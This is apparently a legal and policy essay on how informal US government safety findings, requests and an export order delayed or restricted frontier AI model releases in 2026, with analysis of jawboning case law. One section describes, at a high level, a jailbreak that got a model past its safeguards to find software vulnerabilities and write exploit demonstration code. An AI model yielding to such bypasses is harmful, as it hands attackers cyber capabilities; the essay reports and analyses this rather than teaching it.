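# When Informal Government Safety Findings Delay Frontier AI Releases: Coercion, Due Process and Judicial Review

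## Who tests frontier models and what legal power they have

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, the companies that build them have voluntarily let government specialists in the United States and Britain examine them before release. The specialists look mainly for national security risks, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. No statute in either country lets the testers stop a release. But in 2026, US officials with security concerns asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one model, GPT-5.6, and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of another, Fable 5. The voluntary arrangements had not settled what a developer or a court can do when a safety finding that is not legally binding holds back a model.

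In a pre-release test, the developer lets testers put questions and tasks to the unreleased model. Developers "frequently" supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The aim, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), is to understand what the model can do without them. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. Testers also leave the safeguards on and try to get round them.

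Testing produces a finding, which is a conclusion about what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites a typical one. British testers found that Anthropic's model Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. A result obtained with the safeguards off shows what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections. It doesn't establish how dangerous the product on sale would be, so an official who treats it as grounds for delay must also judge how likely the safeguards are to fail.

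Test findings go to the developer, since the US agreements are meant to encourage what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". They also go to officials elsewhere in government. Evaluators from several agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from across the government, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The public learns much less. In June 2026, administration officials told the US testing unit to pause public reports of its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report.

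### CAISI and AISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, evaluates frontier models. According to Tom's Hardware, it began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. It first reached agreements with developers in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that gave it access to their models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as agreements without legal force. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older partnerships continued under "updated MOUs", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were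 still unreleased.

CAISI cannot license a model, fine a developer or forbid a release. Ball and Frazier thought the rest of the executive branch probably could not even force developers to submit to testing. They quickly dismissed the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis of many US sanctions), because courts would be unlikely to accept such a stretched reading of either. They spent longer on the Defense Production Act of 1950, since President Biden had relied on it to require AI testing in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts, and Title III lets him subsidise the production of critical goods. Title VII comes closest, because it includes a power to gather information from industry. But Ball and Frazier read it as a power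 to inspect books, records and property for weak points in supply chains, which would not easily cover forcing a developer to disclose a model. Their shortlist did not include export-control law.

Ball and Frazier offer two reasons why developers agree to testing. A company that skips the test will be blamed if a wave of cyberattacks follows its launch, and cooperating is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory scheme. The second reason makes it a little harder to call the testing voluntary, because it applies only while stricter regulation remains a real possibility.

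Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too started in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* describes the deal as legally non-binding. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that took part, along with ten countries and the European Union.

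Later British arrangements were also voluntary. The AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI an ongoing voluntary collaboration to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Developers still gave the testers "deep system access" in 2025, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) records a "shared intent" to collaborate.

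The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on July 8, 2026 that AISI already received pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Britain had announced no mandatory testing as of August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

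AISI depends on others' consent to test models. That September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the administration had taken steps to secure US systems, according to a press account carried in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had no legal means of insisting on access. The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

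### Executive Order 14409

CAISI's agreements were the entire formal US system until June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Much of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences, but Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models. Under it, the secretaries of the Treasury, of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for developers' participation. They had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

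Section 3(a) provides for a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The drafting leaves some doubt about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model has passed it, or both. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both and objects that one official then writes the standard and applies it with no outside check. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee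 of seeing the results for its own model.

Section 3(b) calls for a "voluntary framework" and lists what developers "would be able to" do under it:

- Under paragraph (i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- Under paragraph (ii), it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which need not be the public launch. The order fixes no interval between the two.
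- Under paragraph (iii), the developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets no criteria for choosing a partner. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) supported an earlier draft with a similar provision but conceded that it gave officials "a lever to pick winners and losers".

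Section 3 also sets no standard that a model must pass. As far as this text goes, a developer could release a model the day after it alarmed the testers, and a developer that never asked for a test would break no rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists refusal by major developers as one possible gap in coverage. The missing details were left to the framework. The White House completed it in August but, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), planned to show it only to participating companies.

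Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The administration gave up little by including this disclaimer. A writer in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that a president needs a statute to create a licensing scheme and that this order invokes none. The disclaimer also limits only the powers officials can claim under section 3, not those they hold under other laws. Section 5(a) separately preserves every agency's existing legal authority, which would include the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

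Under section 5(c), the order creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders include this language. A developer would therefore have to sue under some other law to hold officials to the 30-day limit or to challenge the voluntary framework for having turned into a licence.

In early May, the White House was considering a formal government review of all new models, while some officials wanted first access without any power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The milder approach prevailed. A draft of the text with a 90-day window was ready for signature on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, while executives were flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of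 it". Frazier and Rozenshtein write that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning, reportedly to pass on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

The version that Trump signed twelve days later cut the window to 30 days. Accounts differ on whether it also added the disclaimer in section 3(c). Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats the disclaimer as an addition made after May, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had quoted the same words from the leaked draft a week before the signing. Their account is the better evidence, and if it is right, Sacks and his allies feared a licensing regime even though the draft already contained the disclaimer.

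### Findings, requests and orders

Suppose CAISI's testers conclude that a new model can break into a well-defended company network. This is a finding, and nobody is legally required to act on it. If a White House official then phones the developer and asks for a month's delay, that is a request. The developer has no legal duty to comply and faces no legal penalty for refusing. A letter from the Commerce Department forbidding the developer to give foreign customers access without a licence would be an order, enforceable by fines or prosecution.

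The US government used both of the stronger forms, a request and an order, in June 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the government's order over Fable 5 a "chaotic federal ban" on foreign users. The categories can overlap in practice, because a developer that wants government contracts or fears an imminent order may find an informal request impossible to refuse. A finding or request that is legally optional but compulsory in effect is a de facto mandate.

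Three bodies of US law offer a developer some protection, and each applies to some forms of government pressure better than others. The First Amendment allows officials to persuade a private party but forbids them to coerce it into suppressing speech. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. This rule helps a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies act. It lets people harmed by an agency ask a court to set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions, but generally only those that count as "final agency action", meaning they end the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. An order can meet that test far more easily than a finding.

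The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice of the government's reasons and a chance to answer them. A developer that invokes this protection must first show that the government deprived it of liberty or property, rather than that it lost something by choosing to cooperate.

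## How a finding turns into a delayed release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total looking for ways round Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* cites an Axios report that Anthropic notified the government several times and met no objection. Pre-release testing therefore did not delay Fable 5. The government acted three days after the launch, on information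 from a private company.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way past the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

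Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that, according to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic mentioned no such request in either of its two public statements. The company did build a fix after the order took effect, so the two sides may have disagreed less about repairing the safeguards than about withdrawing Fable 5 in the meantime.

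At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on export-control regulations. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

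The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The company argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It said that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

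The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove reports. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on general release the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

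Anthropic also made commitments. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The Next Web wrote that these conditions read like "the price of getting back online". Anthropic's own list was longer, and included expanded early access for designated officials to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's evaluators. The company also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the promises covered models that Anthropic had yet to build, while the order concerned two models already on the market.

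### The dispute over the bypass

According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

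Anthropic's explanation depends on how it had set Fable 5's classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests and also a wide band of probably harmless ones, so that fewer dangerous requests slip through. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only as far as the margin makes the model do something it would normally refuse, but nothing that helps an attacker much. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in this category. It distinguished this kind of jailbreak from a narrow harmful one, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them. According to the company, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

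On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. It named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios in a remark quoted by Brown that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic is the only source for this. The company's first account, on June 12, was also incomplete. It described a demonstration that had found a few known, minor flaws, but the company did not mention the exploit code until June 30.

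Anthropic's comparison, however, measures only what Amazon produced with the bypass, so it can't rule out that a more determined attacker would have got further. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. The Next Web mentions a reported fear, based only on anonymous sources, that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the exploit. Anthropic itself expected someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, so an official could accept all its test results and still worry about the next jailbreak. That worry would have been a forecast, though, and the letter to Anthropic included no evidence for one.

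The two sides also had no common scale for measuring a jailbreak. Anthropic later proposed one with four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on the fourth, because Anthropic's description suggests that the prompt was quite simple. An official worried about how fast a technique might spread and a developer looking at what it unlocks could disagree about how urgent the same report is.

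Brown suspects another motive. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June 12 order online. Brown also asks why a model too dangerous for foreigners, including allies, should be safe with Americans. This may be because the government used export controls, which govern what reaches foreigners and give officials little power over domestic users. Rozenshtein notes a report that the government had no plans to control comparable models from other companies, but within two weeks it was pressing OpenAI over one. That makes it harder to believe that officials cared only about punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

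### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable 5 shutdown, and officials had previewed the model's abilities, a source told Axios. On June 24, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Information. The request came from ONCD and OSTP. The same day, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' source attributed the intervention to GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed.

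In a memo the next day, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, described the arrangement in milder terms, as a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said it supplied names and the government gave feedback. They also report that customers had to be cleared before they got access. About 20 partners took part, according to Quartz (2026). These accounts are consistent if OpenAI treated an unfavourable response as a veto, but none mentions a customer whom officials turned down.

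OpenAI's own assessment did not require the government's restriction. Under the company's safety policy, a model that reaches the "Cyber Critical" threshold needs the strictest handling, and OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not reach it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. Yet OpenAI also cited uncertainty about such tests as a reason for a "phased release", so some of the caution was its own. The public record doesn't show how quickly it would have launched the model without the government's involvement.

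CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report on the end of the restrictions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The general launch followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the law, because no statute or order required OpenAI to ask. The statement is much harder to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's wish for approval across government. A week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic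 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" was accurate in Anthropic's case, because an order was in force and only the government could lift it.

The preview looked something like the trusted-partner stage in Executive Order 14409, but the White House had not yet finished the framework for that stage, so OpenAI was following a process with no published criteria or fixed end date. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

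### Why a developer goes along with a request

Regulated companies in other industries often do what an agency suggests even when they are legally free to ignore it. To find out why, Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) studied guidance, the memos, bulletins and manuals in which agencies explain how they plan to use their powers. Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. Nearly half worked in industry, about a quarter were career agency officials, and most of the others worked for campaign groups or unions. Of the 100 interviewees outside government, 58 had once worked for an agency. Almost half of all interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the rest covered six other fields, including aviation, banking and workplace safety.

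He started with contacts at a federal body that studies agency procedure and asked each interviewee to suggest others. This is a sensible way to approach a subject that nobody has systematically studied, but the sample is not random. His study can show how the pressure works and where it is strong, but not what share of all companies feel it.

Parrillo found that companies often face "overwhelming practical pressure" to follow guidance, but that this pressure varies widely between fields. He traced the pressure to four features of regulation, the most powerful of which is a requirement to get approval before selling something. A former senior FDA official gave him two rules for a drug company seeking approval: "find out what FDA wants", then "do it and don't argue".

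Much of this power comes from delay. Carmakers can't ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a former EPA official told Parrillo that the agency could put a company's investment at risk just by continuing to ask questions. The official thought a carmaker could sue over a five-year delay, but not over a delay of one or two years, which would be enough to let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its permit can keep operating under the old one, so delay does it little harm and it pushes back harder.

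In June OpenAI was in the same position as the carmaker. No law made it wait for CAISI, but once it agreed to wait, every extra day of testing cost it sales while Anthropic and the Chinese developers kept working. Two weeks is a long time in this market. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei later called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

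Another of Parrillo's examples shows how AI developers may be worse off than companies under a formal approval system. A pesticide maker follows EPA guidance closely until it gets its registration. After that, the agency can cancel it only through a lengthy proceeding, and the maker can answer new suggestions with "thanks, we're not interested". Anthropic had no such security after its launch. Commerce took three days to force Fable 5 off the market, without a hearing. Fable 5 was still offline when Altman briefed his staff on June 24. OpenAI had begun cooperating before that shutdown, so fear of an export order can't fully explain its conduct, but by late June it knew that refusing might bring one.

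The second feature is a continuing relationship with the agency. Companies that an agency monitors constantly will eventually break some rule, so they build goodwill in advance, partly by following guidance. Frontier developers deal with the same few officials on every major model. OpenAI said it accepted the preview as the best route to wider availability while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic also had other business at stake. It still relied heavily on federal contracts, according to Bove, and had just filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. Open hostility from the administration, or the chance that officials might switch off its main product again, could have put that listing in doubt.

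Parrillo's third feature is the growth of compliance departments, whose staff have professional reasons to stay on good terms with regulators. The June episodes offer little evidence on this. However, the technical teams both companies assigned to work with government evaluators could come to play a similar role.

The last feature is the threat of enforcement after the fact. This threat grows with the chance of getting caught, the likely penalty, and the burden of an investigation, whatever its outcome. Parrillo lists the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection work, which relies on bringing cases afterwards, among the areas where companies feel less need to follow guidance. His evidence suggests that an investigation alone would move an AI developer less than an export order or an open-ended wait for test results, although a company about to sell shares might seem especially vulnerable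 to one. None of the accounts of the June episodes describes a threat to investigate.

Concern for their reputation also pushes developers to delay a release. Ball and Frazier expected developers to fear blame after an attack, but in June Sacks publicly accused Anthropic although no attack had occurred. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

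Parrillo's findings on motive are harder to apply to AI releases. He concluded that officials usually aren't trying to coerce anyone, because the pressure comes from approval systems and penalties that Congress created. Congress created no system for approving AI models. Guidance is also a general statement, open to every company in an industry, whereas in June officials approached companies privately, one at a time. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, co-author of *Kicking the Tires* and a former Trump administration adviser, who complained that it had "no consistent rules". An official who singles out one developer has made a choice and can't attribute all of the pressure to the structure of a statute, though this doesn't prove bad faith.

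### What the testing institutes contributed

The public record does not show a finding by CAISI or AISI delaying a release on its own in either episode. The US government and AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the launch went ahead. Amazon's researchers reported the bypass, and Commerce issued the order. It is unclear whether any government tester had reproduced the bypass before the letter went out. If Anthropic reported it correctly, CAISI's only known conclusion about the safeguards supported putting Fable 5 back on sale.

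Two White House offices asked for the limit on GPT-5.6, and CAISI did its further testing while the limit was in place. The general launch had to wait for the tests to finish, but there is no public sign that the results were alarming, so the delay was due more to the lack of a finding than to an adverse one. A developer challenging such a delay would have trouble using test results against the government, because there may not be any while the delay lasts.

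The public record is thin, so some caution is needed. CAISI had been told to pause its public reports that same month, so a damaging result could have influenced officials without becoming public. Officials had also previewed GPT-5.6 before they made their request, and whatever they concluded about its "Mythos-like" abilities was a finding in the broad sense. Even so, in both cases someone with more power than a tester had to decide that the information justified a delay. The White House made that decision for GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department made it for Fable 5.

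### Anthropic's own delay in November

On November 30 Amodei announced a delay that he said Anthropic had chosen for itself. Lotz reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, so the delay affected development rather than a finished product. Amodei said Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). He said no security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the delay in January if it was unhappy with its progress.

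Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei set no fixed length for this pause, although the headline gives six weeks as the length of the release delay. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

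The November release pause closely resembles what officials had reportedly asked for in June, to keep a model off the market until its safeguards were better. But Anthropic made the November decision itself. It judged its own classifiers, knew exactly what was wrong with them and could lift the pause when it was satisfied, whereas in June it had a letter without specifics and needed Commerce's agreement to restore access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that voluntary and required restraint both have a place, writing that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

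Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, especially one that had yet to hold up a product. The company was also under outside pressure when it made the decision. More than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day of its market debut to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before. But protesters and former employees can't revoke a company's access to its foreign customers, as a government can.

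## How courts separate persuasion from coercion

The First Amendment allows officials to ask a private company for something, argue with it, criticise it in public and warn it about risks. They may not threaten it in order to suppress its speech or the speech of someone who relies on it to publish. An official who can cut off a company's foreign customers may get what he wants just by asking. Even if releasing a model counts as speech, an AI developer has to show that officials coerced it, and judges have disagreed for decades about how to tell coercion from persuasion.

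### A commission with no power to punish

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission could educate the public about indecent books and recommend prosecutions, but it couldn't prosecute anyone or ban anything. Its members voted to label publications, including the novel *Peyton Place*, "objectionable" for readers under 18, and the commission sent notices to distributors. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* quotes a typical early letter, in which the commission's secretary wrote that police chiefs had the list and that the attorney general would act "in case of non-compliance". The attorney general had no duty to do so. The commission later softened the wording to say that cooperation would make it unnecessary to recommend prosecution.

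Police officers followed up by visiting the distributor for Bantam Books and three other New York publishers to ask what he had done about the list. He withdrew the titles, and the publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court saw nothing wrong. It reasoned that the distributor could have ignored the notices, since the only risk was prosecution, and only if the books were obscene.

The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan accepted that the distributor could have refused without breaking the law, but concluded that it had not complied voluntarily, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. He cited the wording of the notices ("phrased virtually as orders"), the police visits, and the commission's evident aim of getting the books off the shelves.

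In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, Genevieve Lakier (2026), a law professor at the University of Chicago, draws on legal commentary from the 1950s to explain why the state court's advice was no use to a bookseller. Any one title earned a shop very little, while an obscenity prosecution could ruin its reputation even if the shop won. The Supreme Court also objected that the commission got books withdrawn without proving anything, whereas a prosecutor must prove in court that a particular book is obscene. The Court therefore did not consider which of the 106 listed titles were obscene or weigh the publishers' rights against the state's interest in reducing juvenile crime. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that a bookseller who disagreed with the commission could defend the book in court like anyone else.

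Brennan allowed officials to talk privately with a distributor if they were genuinely trying to help him obey a valid law and stay out of court. He faulted the commission for calling publications objectionable without giving reasons, which left distributors to guess at the legal risk.

Under *Bantam Books*, CAISI's lack of enforcement power would not protect its staff if they sent a developer a bad test result and hinted that another part of the Commerce Department would punish a launch. A test result sent on its own has none of the features Justice Brennan objected to in that case.

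### Sixty years of disagreement

The Supreme Court did not decide another case of this kind until 2024. Lakier writes that the lower courts split in the meantime. Some judges asked what the official was trying to do and how the recipient would have understood it. Others also required a certain amount of force.

*R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984) shows how demanding the second approach could be. A Pennsylvania borough wrote to a bank suggesting that it remove some billboards from its land. The bank needed the borough's approval to develop the site, and its manager testified that he had wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, still found no coercion, because the council could threaten nothing worse than civil proceedings under a zoning ordinance that nobody had drafted yet.

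The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for Washington, took a similar approach in *Penthouse v. Meese* (1991). A Justice Department commission had written to 7-Eleven and other retailers that a witness had named them as sellers of pornography, and invited them to respond before it listed them in its report. 7-Eleven stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*. The court ruled that the commission had threatened nobody, whatever the retailers might have thought, and worried that a stricter rule would leave officials "virtually immobilized". The decision could matter a good deal to AI developers because the officials they would be suing work in Washington, where trial judges must follow the D.C. Circuit.

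By contrast, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, found coercion in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, wanted to cut off the revenue of Backpage.com, a classified-advertising website that carried sex-related ads. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to "cease and desist" from allowing their cards to be used to buy ads there. He reminded the companies of their duty to report suspicious transactions and cited the federal money-laundering statute, although he had no power to prosecute anyone under it. His staff then telephoned to say that he was about to hold a press conference, and that its tone would depend on what the companies did. Someone at one of the companies thought this looked a lot like blackmail. Both companies stopped allowing their cards to be used on the site.

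The court ruled against Dart even though it doubted that anyone would ever prosecute a card company over the ads. A threat can be unlawful even if it is empty, and companies dislike hearing from a law-enforcement official that he will "sic the feds on them". Dart had no direct authority over Visa or Mastercard, but he had hinted at action by people who did. The card companies' denials that he had coerced them did not persuade the court either. That seems right, since a company that has just given in to an official may need his goodwill again and has reason to describe the decision as its own.

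### Vullo and the four factors

By 2024 several appeals courts, including the Second, Fifth and Ninth Circuits, were sorting persuasion from coercion with the same four questions:

- What words and tone did the official use?
- Did the official have regulatory authority over the recipient?
- Did the recipient perceive a threat?
- Did the official mention adverse consequences for refusing?

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, used them to reject a claim by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with the NRA. According to the NRA's complaint, she told one insurer privately that she would overlook unrelated infractions if it stopped providing NRA-branded policies. She also published guidance letters asking companies to consider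 the "reputational risks" of dealing with gun-promotion groups. One company she was investigating allegedly told the NRA that it would have to drop the group because it feared losing its New York licence.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had a plausible claim. There had been no trial, so the justices assumed the allegations were true and did not find that Vullo had coerced anyone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether the official's conduct, "viewed in context, could be reasonably understood to convey a threat" of government action to punish or suppress speech. She treated considerations like the four factors as "helpful guideposts" for answering that question.

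The Second Circuit had found the wording of Vullo's letters "even-handed". The Supreme Court read the letters alongside the private meeting and her powers, so their polite tone was not enough to defeat the coercion claim. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the Second Circuit had erred partly by judging each allegation in isolation.

Regulatory authority matters because people feel less free to ignore an official who has a lot of it. Vullo could open investigations, refer cases for prosecution and negotiate large penalties. But Sotomayor wrote that an official's power is "not dispositive", so having or lacking it doesn't settle whether the official coerced anyone.

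Courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood the official to convey, and they treat the recipient's reaction as evidence of that. An official can break the rule against coercion even if the company refuses to give in.

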